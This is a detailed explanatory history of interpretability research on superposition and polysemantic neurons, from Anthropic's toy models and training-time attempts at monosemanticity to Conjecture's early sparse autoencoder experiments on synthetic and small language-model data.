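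They expected these fractions to vary smoothly with sparsity. Instead, the fractions clustered at a few values, which Elhage and colleagues traced to particular geometric shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

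Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. The two are related because, if the network stores a fixed number of equally important features, all with vectors of length 1 and zero biases, the only thing left to minimise is the interference between points on a sphere. In larger spaces the network tends to combine small shapes at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For instance, five features in three dimensions form a triangle, whose features each score ⅔, and a separate opposite pair, whose features each score ½.

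These shapes depend on the features being identical and independent. In a network with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer than the others. The pentagon bent at first, but when the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. Features that tend to occur together were stored at right angles if there was room. With less room, they were stored side by side, and with still less, the network stored only a combination of them. Features that never occur together tended to be stored in opposite directions.

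Real features are correlated and unequal, and the researchers thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. Anthropic later revised this picture of evenly spaced features after studying a real language model.

The number of features that a network can store this way also has a limit, because with more features in total, more of them are present at once and their interference adds up. Using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues estimate that m must be at least proportional to

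−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)

For a given sparsity, then, the maximum number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially. It also grows with sparsity, rising nearly sevenfold if each feature appears in one input in 1,000 rather than one in 100.

### Computing with features in superposition

So far the networks had only stored and recovered features, but MLP layers also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer, which made features line up with neurons in some conditions. But the task didn't require the extra ReLU, and the network tended to learn ways around it, such as shifting all its neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore chose a task that requires a ReLU in the hidden layer.

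The task was to output the absolute value of every feature. Features could now be negative, with values between −1 and 1, and the network had separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron handles positive values and the other negative values. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Another network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way.

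When each feature was always present, or present 30 per cent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 per cent a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 3 per cent a small number each represented many unimportant features. At these intermediate frequencies, single-feature and polysemantic neurons existed side by side in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. By 0.1 per cent all the neurons were highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

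One trick the network learned uses a neuron with unequal weights. Suppose its input weights are 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and its output weights are ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so it correctly adds 1 to B's output but wrongly adds ¼ to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. A second neuron cancels this large error by strongly suppressing B's output whenever A is positive. If that pushes B's output below zero, the final ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct when B is absent, as it usually is.

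Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations nearly always came from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in the SoLU models.

From these results, Elhage and colleagues proposed that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one in which each feature has its own neuron. Computing absolute values is a convenient case because the network treats each feature separately. They left open how much computation that combines features can work the same way.

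### Sharing as a budget

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was studying toy models at the same time. In October 2022, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues explained in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* why some features share dimensions while others get a whole dimension or nothing. They used the same measure as Anthropic's dimensionality but called it capacity. Each feature can have a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

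Training should then keep moving capacity to the feature where a little more would reduce the loss most, until all the features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more. Some features are so important that they would still benefit more than the sharing features even with a full dimension, so each keeps one to itself. Others would benefit so little that they get no capacity. Features share dimensions only if returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension helps a feature more than the second half does. If returns increase, it is better to give one feature the whole dimension.

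To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues built a model that they could solve exactly. It has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of all the features with too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The capacity of a feature with importance v comes out as

C = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v/λ − 2/(k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. The formula applies when k is above 3. Otherwise returns don't diminish, and every feature gets all or nothing.

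Kurtosis rises with sparsity. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, is equally likely to take any value between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. Such features can therefore share only if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and under the formula, features can share if the most important is at most 8.5 times as important as the least.

In both toy models, important features get their own dimension, unimportant ones get none, and sparse features in between share dimensions. Anthropic's model tends to sort the sharing features into many small groups, such as opposite pairs, and the groups don't interfere with one another. Redwood's model puts them all into one large group. With small groups, one could choose axes so that each mixes only a few features, but in a large group each axis mixes many. How hard polysemantic neurons are to interpret may therefore depend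 on the architecture and the task, and we can't tell from either toy model which pattern occurs in the MLP layers of a language model.

### From toy models to real ones

The toy models showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. The networks learned to store extra features because doing so reduced their error, except when the features were common or the ReLU was missing. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced some of the basic results before publication, working from the description in a draft.

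These results don't show that language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues chose data with more features than dimensions, made those features sparse, and trained the network to recover all of them. A language model needs features only to the extent that they help it predict text, and nobody had measured how many useful features text contains or how sparse they are. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

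"Toy Models of Superposition" points to several facts that fit its account. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and so rarer. The first MLP layer of a language model is extremely polysemantic and seems to handle very rare features, such as the word "die" in Afrikaans. But researchers already knew this when they built the toy models, so these facts support the account less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

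Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Scherlis and colleagues note that a network with no more features than neurons might store them in directions rotated relative to the neurons, so that each neuron still responds to several features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons to such a change of basis. That explanation suits the residual stream better than MLP layers, which have a privileged basis. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

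*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also reports that more than 60 per cent of GPT-2's most active neurons are the same for both classes of review in a standard film-review dataset. This is weak evidence even of polysemanticity, since a neuron that responds only to words about films would be active for both classes. In 2023, researchers began to test individual neurons in language models more carefully, using a method called sparse probing.

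Later work has connected superposition to scaling laws, which describe how language models' prediction error falls in a regular way as the models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a slightly modified version of Anthropic's toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training pulls the feature vectors towards zero or towards length 1.

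With little superposition, most of the error came from features that the network didn't store. How this error fell as the network widened depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature and the error came from interference. The error then fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because when many vectors share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m.

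Liu and colleagues then examined real models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied the matrix that turns a model's final vector into token scores. The average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m. Once they subtracted a constant for error that doesn't depend on model size, the prediction error fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. The published results for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, gave a power of 0.88. Both are close to the power of 1 that the toy model predicts.

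The result about overlaps is less informative than it looks. These models have tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors could not all be at right angles, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The match between the powers is better evidence, but it is indirect. Part of a model's error comes from its layers rather than its final matrix, and Liu and colleagues could only suggest that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts an error proportional to 1/m for a different reason, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Most importantly, treating tokens as features does not test whether MLP layers and the residual stream hold more abstract features in superposition, which is the question interpretability researchers care about.

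### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to solve this problem mainly for safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could start to make claims about what the model will never do. Without a complete list, they can't rule anything out. The list would include features for deception, because any model that understands people needs to represent it, so researchers would have to show that these features play no part in certain computations. The paper describes three ways to get a complete list, all of which the team thought possible for toy models but very difficult for large language models.

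One approach is to train an ordinary model and then find an overcomplete dictionary of its feature directions, using the sparse coding methods that Yun and colleagues had applied to BERT. This doesn't hurt the model's performance. But nobody knows how many directions to look for, and the features found this way, unlike neurons, are not explicit parts of the network. The team also worried about scale, because the data for a large model might form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many directions as there are neurons. Training also makes this harder, since it has already given the model as much superposition as helps its performance.

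A hybrid approach would train a model with somewhat less superposition and then look for a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because a fully trained model already has the amount that minimises its loss, and small changes near a minimum make very little difference.

The most direct approach is to train models that have no superposition, as the team had attempted with SoLU. This is easy in the toy models, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. Training the toy models to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs also reduced superposition, but eliminating it this way took changes 80 per cent as large as the inputs.

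Removing superposition from a language model could greatly reduce its performance. Many features are extremely rare. For example, the researchers note that language models have learned about some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Superposition may therefore let a model perform like a much larger one. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition, so that small models can match bigger ones. If they are right, developers have a commercial reason to encourage it, even though it makes models harder to interpret.

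Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way to avoid superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. Superposition reduces the number of neurons a model needs, but developers' main expense is computation. If a model could skip the neurons it doesn't need for a token, it could have more neurons in total and give more features their own. The phase changes also gave the team some hope, because they suggest that superposition can disappear completely under the right conditions. Even a model that performed poorly would be useful if it had no superposition, since researchers would know its features and could use them to check their methods for finding features in ordinary models.

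## Late 2022 to 2023: why Anthropic stopped trying to train superposition away

Anthropic's researchers had expected a model without superposition to predict text less well, and they had been willing to accept that for research. By October 2023 they had stopped trying to build one because they had found that a network without superposition can still have polysemantic neurons.

### Equal loss, different neurons

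The first results after the toy-models paper were encouraging. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used 512 artificial features, each present in one input in 64, so that a typical input contained eight. A fixed random matrix P squeezed the list of feature values f into 64 numbers, and a network had to recover the list:

x = Pf

h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

y = W₂h

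Training minimised the squared error between f and y. Unlike Anthropic's basic toy model, this network could have more neurons than features, and the researchers usually gave it 1,024 neurons for 512 features. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total activation when they presented the features one at a time.

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. The networks all reached the same loss, but their neurons differed greatly. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for most features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. They suspected that training had settled into separate basins, regions of low loss with no path of equally low loss between them.

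If so, researchers could choose the basin in which training ended. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so they fired only when a signal was too strong to be interference. In one network, they did not respond to features whose apparent strength was below about 0.4. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. No neuron fires at that level, which leaves training with no gradient, so they added a weak pull on the biases towards zero to bring the neurons back into use, and removed it for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried. An L1 penalty on the activations could make the neurons about as monosemantic, but too strong a penalty hurt performance.

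About 65 neurons in each of these networks remained polysemantic, close to the number of input dimensions. The researchers found that together these neurons passed a nearly linear copy of the input to the output, which slightly raised the estimate for every feature.

The equal loss was specific to this task and depended on having enough neurons. When the network had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss but were harder to reach. A negative starting bias worked reliably only when the learning rate was high or the bias returned to zero more slowly. On the original task, networks with 256 to 512 neurons, at most one per feature, did slightly worse when the researchers pushed them towards monosemantic solutions. Language models are probably in this situation too, with more features than neurons.

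Adding neurons would help, but it takes more computation. To reduce the computation, Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training. This raised the loss so much that a smaller network with all its connections did better for the same amount of computation.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Jermyn and Schiefer later co-wrote Anthropic's main dictionary-learning paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which explains why the team gave up on this approach for language models. The paper describes several attempts to make a model's activations sparse during training. In the most extreme, the activations were one-hot, meaning only one neuron in the layer could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons. Yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

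Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although researchers often treat the two problems as one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a simple example. A small network can approximate the product of two numbers, x and y, using some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Every neuron then responds to both inputs, even though there are only two features to represent.

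In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary research notes, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe two neurons from real sparse models. The first came from a one-layer language model trained to have sparse activations. It fired on "it" before "'s", on "and" before a slash, and on "many" or "some" before "of". No other neuron fired to distinguish these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP layer, also carried information about the current token. Training for sparsity had moved the superposition from the MLP layer alone to the layer and the residual stream together. Chen and Olah considered this worse, since the residual stream has no privileged basis.

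They then closed this route by training a model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream, which severely reduced the model's performance. Even when only one neuron fired at a time, some neurons were polysemantic. One fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where the model predicted "acy".

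A neuron can do this because the model turns its output into scores and then applies a softmax, which gives most of the probability to the highest score. Suppose a neuron's activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the scores for the three matching tokens are

(x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8)

At x = 1 the scores are (1, 0, −3), so A's token scores highest. At x = 2 they are (2, 3, 2), so B's does, and at x = 3 they are (3, 6, 7), so C's does. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the predictions almost certain. The three features share one direction and differ only in strength, which breaks the assumption that each feature has its own direction. Chen and Olah thought this would be even harder to work with than ordinary superposition.

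### Why cross-entropy favours mixed neurons

Bricken and colleagues explain the result with an example that can be worked by hand. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, that exactly one is present at a time, and that each is always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

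If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it must divide its prediction among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always divides its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2. The table also shows the loss under squared error, which is not in the paper. For squared error, the target output is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others.

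| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The mixed neuron is clearly better under cross-entropy, even though there is no superposition. The neuron provides the most information when it is on half the time, and it is off too often if it fires only on A.

Mixing features can also give a lower loss with more than one neuron. Suppose there are eight equally common features and three neurons, at most one of which can fire. If three features get a neuron each, the other five are indistinguishable, and the loss is ⅝ ln 5 ≈ 1.01. Grouping the features in pairs instead gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, as before. The advantage of mixing disappears once there are seven neurons, which are enough to tell all eight features apart. The argument therefore applies only when neurons are scarce,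 and they weren't in Jermyn's 1,024-neuron networks.

It also depends on how common the features are. If A is present more than 40 per cent of the time and the other three share the remainder equally, the neuron does better by firing on A alone. But most features of text are far rarer than that, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to language models.

A bigger gap is that the example doesn't explain why neurons mix *unrelated* features. In the example, the loss is the same whichever two features share the neuron. In real text, merging two features that predict similar tokens should raise the loss less, and the result might not look polysemantic. A neuron for Mondays and Tuesdays would look like a neuron for weekdays. The "it", "and" and "many" neuron suggests a possible explanation: the rest of the model can easily tell unrelated contexts apart. Still, the claim that training generally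 favors mixed neurons in language models rests more on Anthropic's experiments than on this example, and both neurons Chen and Olah describe come from one-layer models.

The argument does not apply to squared error because, in this example, squared error depends only on how many groups the neuron divides the features into. Both solutions make two groups, so they tie, and other factors can break the tie. If errors on A count double, a neuron that fires only on A has a loss of 0.5, while one that fires on A or B has a loss of 0.625. An L1 penalty also favours the neuron that fires only on A, because it is active half as often. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error throughout, so their success gave Anthropic little evidence about models trained to predict text.

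A language model can't simply switch to squared error, but a dictionary learned afterwards can use squared error because it only has to reconstruct the model's activations. This removes one known reason for dictionary features to be polysemantic, though it doesn't guarantee monosemantic ones.

### The turn to dictionaries, and to a weaker algorithm

The team had changed direction by the spring of 2023. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, published on 24 May, reports that several months of ad hoc experiments had convinced the researchers that superposition would have no easy solution. They were now focusing on applying dictionary learning to ordinary trained models, the second strategy in the toy-models paper, and hoped either to find superposition in real models or to get strong evidence against this way of decoding it. The notes don't mention the problem with cross-entropy, which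 Bricken and colleagues explained in October, so it isn't clear when the team discovered it.

The researchers also had to choose between classical algorithms, which solve for each vector's coefficients separately, and the faster sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods but set them aside, reporting significant problems with overfitting.

In an early project, the team tried a variety of dictionary-learning algorithms on networks that classified handwritten digits and had only 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many of the directions they found looked interpretable, often as templates for different ways of drawing a digit. But Anthropic later reported that accurate reconstructions needed either about as many directions as images in the dataset or many active directions per image. The researchers couldn't tell whether they had found real features or just clusters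 of similar images.

More data should reduce overfitting, but the classical methods are hard to run on very large datasets. Bricken and colleagues eventually trained their autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors because they thought a model trained on a large and varied body of text required that much data.

They also worried that the classical methods were "too strong". Finding the sparsest combination of directions that produces a given vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly, and a language model doesn't solve this problem each time it reads its own activations. A powerful algorithm might therefore find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model can't use. The autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at reading features. This argument is plausible but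 not a proof, because a deep model could also recover a feature gradually over several layers, and a single pass through the encoder might miss it.

The choice was not obvious in May. Tom Henighan and Olah wrote in the Anthropic notes that their concerns were reasons to prefer sparse autoencoders, but that sparse autoencoders were more fragile and more sensitive to training settings. In the same notes, the team still used a classical algorithm for its experiments on synthetic data.

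### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Training-time methods returned in November 2025, when Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They mainly restricted the connections between neurons, whereas Anthropic had restricted how many neurons fire. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Training determined which connections survived, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed their sparse connections at random in advance.

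The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for that task has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

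Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence than a list of passages that activate a neuron. But the researchers examined only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

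The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The team also had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. A weight with a clear role in one task may do something else in other text, so the researchers looked for explanations that hold more generally. According to *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract that appears to describe the same work, they used an automated pipeline built on a language model and tested weights over the full training distribution. They applied it to one of OpenAI's sparse models, to a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction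 of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation, far more than in the dense ones.

These results are consistent with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that changes to architecture can't produce *fully* monosemantic language models. OpenAI's models also learn by minimising cross-entropy and still have polysemantic neurons. Some nodes have a single meaning across all the training data, but in the more complex circuits a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be an advantage, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

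Anthropic also called the whole approach "fundamentally non-viable", which now looks too strong. Its experiments had put pressure on activations, and a model can satisfy that pressure by using one neuron to detect several unrelated things. Limiting the weights makes this harder, since a neuron with only a few incoming connections has less room to do so. Gao and colleagues found that, with sparser weights, more neurons could be active at once without becoming polysemantic. They now want to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits to look for in the most capable systems. Anthropic had originally imagined a similar use for a monosemantic model that was too inefficient to deploy.

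## December 2022 to June 2023: sparse autoencoders tested on data with known features

While Anthropic was still weighing several approaches, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture had already chosen the sparse autoencoder. They posted an unfinished study online in December 2022, three months after the toy-models paper. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they assumed that a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions, and asked whether the simplest dictionary-learning method finds those directions or a different set that reconstructs the activations equally well. They tested this on synthetic data made from features they had chosen themselves, as Anthropic had done with its toy models.

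### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to output a copy of its input. Here the input is an activation vector x with n coordinates. The encoder turns it into m coefficients, and the decoder uses these to add up m directions:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Df = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The network learns W, b and D during training. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and a hidden unit together with its direction is called a dictionary feature. The ReLU keeps the coefficients from going negative. Training minimises

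L = |x − x′|²/n + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)/m

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, whose weight α the researchers choose. They also fixed the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

The penalty lowers the estimated coefficients even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose there is a single unit, the true coefficient is 2, and the loss is (2 − f)² + f, where f is the estimate. The loss is lowest at f = 1.5, not 2. Sharkey later wrote, in a review added below Conjecture's report, that he expected sparse autoencoders to underestimate coefficients systematically for this reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an alternative, the k-sparse autoencoder, which sets the number of active units directly and is easier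 to tune.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example, which is not from the report, shows what the penalty and the encoder each contribute. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

They add up to zero, so adding the same amount t of all three leaves any point where it is. The point 2d₁ can therefore have many different sets of coefficients:

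2d₁ = (2 + t)d₁ + td₂ + td₃

All of them reconstruct the point perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. But the L1 penalty is proportional to 2 + 3t. Since no coefficient can be negative, the penalty is lowest at t = 0, which leaves only the feature that was present.

The encoder has to compute these coefficients in a single step. Suppose it has no biases and its weights are the three directions. It then takes the dot product of the input with each direction and applies the ReLU.

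| Features present | Dot products | Coefficients after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ at strength 2 | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| d₁ and d₂, both at strength 2 | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| d₁ at strength 2, d₂ at strength 1 | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |

The encoder recovers a single feature exactly. When two features are equally strong, it halves both, and when one is half as strong as the other, it misses the weaker one completely. Different weights would only shift the interference. If the encoder measured d₁ in a way that ignored d₂, d₃ would interfere with d₁ twice as much, because the three directions add up to zero. A classical algorithm that searches for the exact solution with the lowest penalty would get all three rows right, so the autoencoder is in this sense the weaker method. As in the toy models, this matters little when features are sparse, because they rarely occur together.

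### Recovering 512 known features

Conjecture's researchers gave 512 features random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of an average of about five features, each at a random strength between 0 and 1. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others, using a correlated random sample to set the frequencies. They drew this sample only once, so the features' frequencies were correlated, but each feature still appeared independently of the others.

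The encoder can detect features much more easily in 256 dimensions than in the plane, because two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/16, positive or negative. Five active features therefore add a false signal of about 0.08 to the dot product for a sixth, while an active feature has an average strength of 0.5. As in the toy models, a slightly negative bias can remove most of this interference.

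The researchers then had to compare the learned directions with the true ones. An autoencoder can learn the features in any order, so for each true direction tᵢ they found the most similar direction in the dictionary, and averaged these similarities over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(tᵢ, dⱼ)

This measure, the mean max cosine similarity, equals 1 if the dictionary contains every true direction, and would be about 0.2 for 512 random directions. It excludes any dictionary direction that isn't the best match for a true feature, so a dictionary that contained all the true features and thousands of meaningless ones would also score 1.

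With 512 hidden units, the autoencoder recovered the true directions well when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times as large also recovered nearly all of them. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding the features that generated it, as did happen when the penalty was too weak. They also tried adding noise to the inputs, which earlier work had suggested makes autoencoders sparse. This recovered the features too, but usually slightly less well, and the noise level had to be set more precisely than the penalty.

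Larger dictionaries needed a larger α, which made the right settings harder to find. This was partly because the researchers had chosen a loss that divides the penalty by m, so doubling the dictionary size halves the penalty on each active unit. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly" and recalled that Logan Smith, who worked on the follow-up research, had noticed the problem.

A more serious limitation is that the features in the synthetic data occurred independently, whereas text has many features that occur only alongside another. Suppose a model has features for mathematics and algebra, with directions at right angles, and algebra never occurs without mathematics. If both are present at strength 1, the true coefficients add to 2. A single unit pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore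 favours a dictionary with one unit for mathematics alone and another for the mixture, whose direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true algebra direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later showed that sparse autoencoders don't reliably separate hierarchical features like these in language models.

### Guessing the number of features

On real activations, researchers can't measure similarity to the true features, so they need another way to choose α and the dictionary size. Conjecture's team tested three possible methods on the synthetic data.

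One method was to look for dead units, which never fire. These appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong, but almost never when the dictionary had no more units than there were features. The largest dictionary that had no dead units at the highest penalty had 512 units, the true number of features, with an α of 0.177.

The team also looked at how the two parts of the loss changed with α. As α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over some range and then jumped. The penalty term also stayed roughly constant over a range before it fell to zero. Recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped.

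The last method compared dictionaries with one another. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match, while two that are wrong will probably be wrong in different ways. The researchers therefore expected a dictionary to match larger ones most closely when it was the right size. On the synthetic data, the match was close at that size, but it was also close for some dictionaries with half as many units as there were features. Those small dictionaries may have learned the most common features, which larger ones would learn too. A close match is therefore evidence that the features are reproducible, but not that the dictionary contains all of them.

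In its May 2023 notes, Anthropic cited these heuristics and tried another approach. It suggested that the right dictionary might be the one that describes the activations with the least information, counting both the dictionary and the coefficients. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it can allow sparser coefficients, which take less. On synthetic data in 32 dimensions, dictionaries with the true number of features had the best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error, as well as the highest mean max cosine similarity.

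This approach has not worked on real networks. In early work on digit classifiers, Anthropic's team looked for a point at which extra features stopped reducing the error much, and found none. By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had seen no compelling sign that measuring information worked on real data either. They suggested that the correct number of features might not be well defined.

### A mismatch with a real language model

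Conjecture's team also trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, 31 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. When they trained sparse autoencoders on its MLP activations, the plots looked different from those for the synthetic data. No units died, even in a dictionary of 102,400. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 units, but the plots didn't clearly show the right dictionary size. The similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4, so they had mostly learned different directions.

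If the dead-unit method worked here, the layer had more than 100,000 features, or about 100 for every neuron. The researchers called this very weak evidence. They warned that if the estimate was right, using the method on the largest models might cost more than training them. They also wrote that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive, though Anthropic soon moved away from that approach.

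The low agreement between dictionaries was a good reason to doubt the figure, since it suggested that the autoencoders had not learned a stable set of features. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

The report lists several possible reasons for the mismatch. The dictionaries may have been too small or not trained for long enough. The real activations may have been noisy, or their features may not have had consistent directions. The synthetic data also had only twice as many features as dimensions, and its features could point in any direction, while MLP activations are usually positive.

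*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted in April 2023, described further experiments from January and February. The new language model still had six layers, but its residual stream was only 16 coordinates wide and its MLP layers had 64 neurons each. The synthetic data now had 512 features in 64 dimensions, or eight per dimension. This time the plots for the model and the synthetic data looked much more alike. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the third MLP layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and that about 600 of these were easy to label.

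The researchers suspected that the autoencoders in the first report were severely undertrained. That is plausible, but they had also changed the size of the language model, the amount of superposition in the synthetic data and the distribution of its feature frequencies, so the closer match doesn't show which change mattered.

The slides label a random sample of 31 dictionary features. Some features seem clear, such as those for commas after numbers, Greek letters, and the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But Sharkey and colleagues marked six features as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and some of the others also combine unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". They chose the labels by looking at the examples that activated each feature most, a kind of evidence that had already misled researchers studying BERT. They had not yet compared the features with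 neurons or random directions, but listed this as a next step.

### Replications, and contact between the groups

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiments. In early June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith replicated the results on synthetic data and released their code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated them by then, and Bricken and colleagues credit Robert Huben with a partial replication. These replications make it unlikely that the original result came from a bug. But repeating a test on synthetic data adds little evidence about language models, since it doesn't test whether the data resemble real activations.

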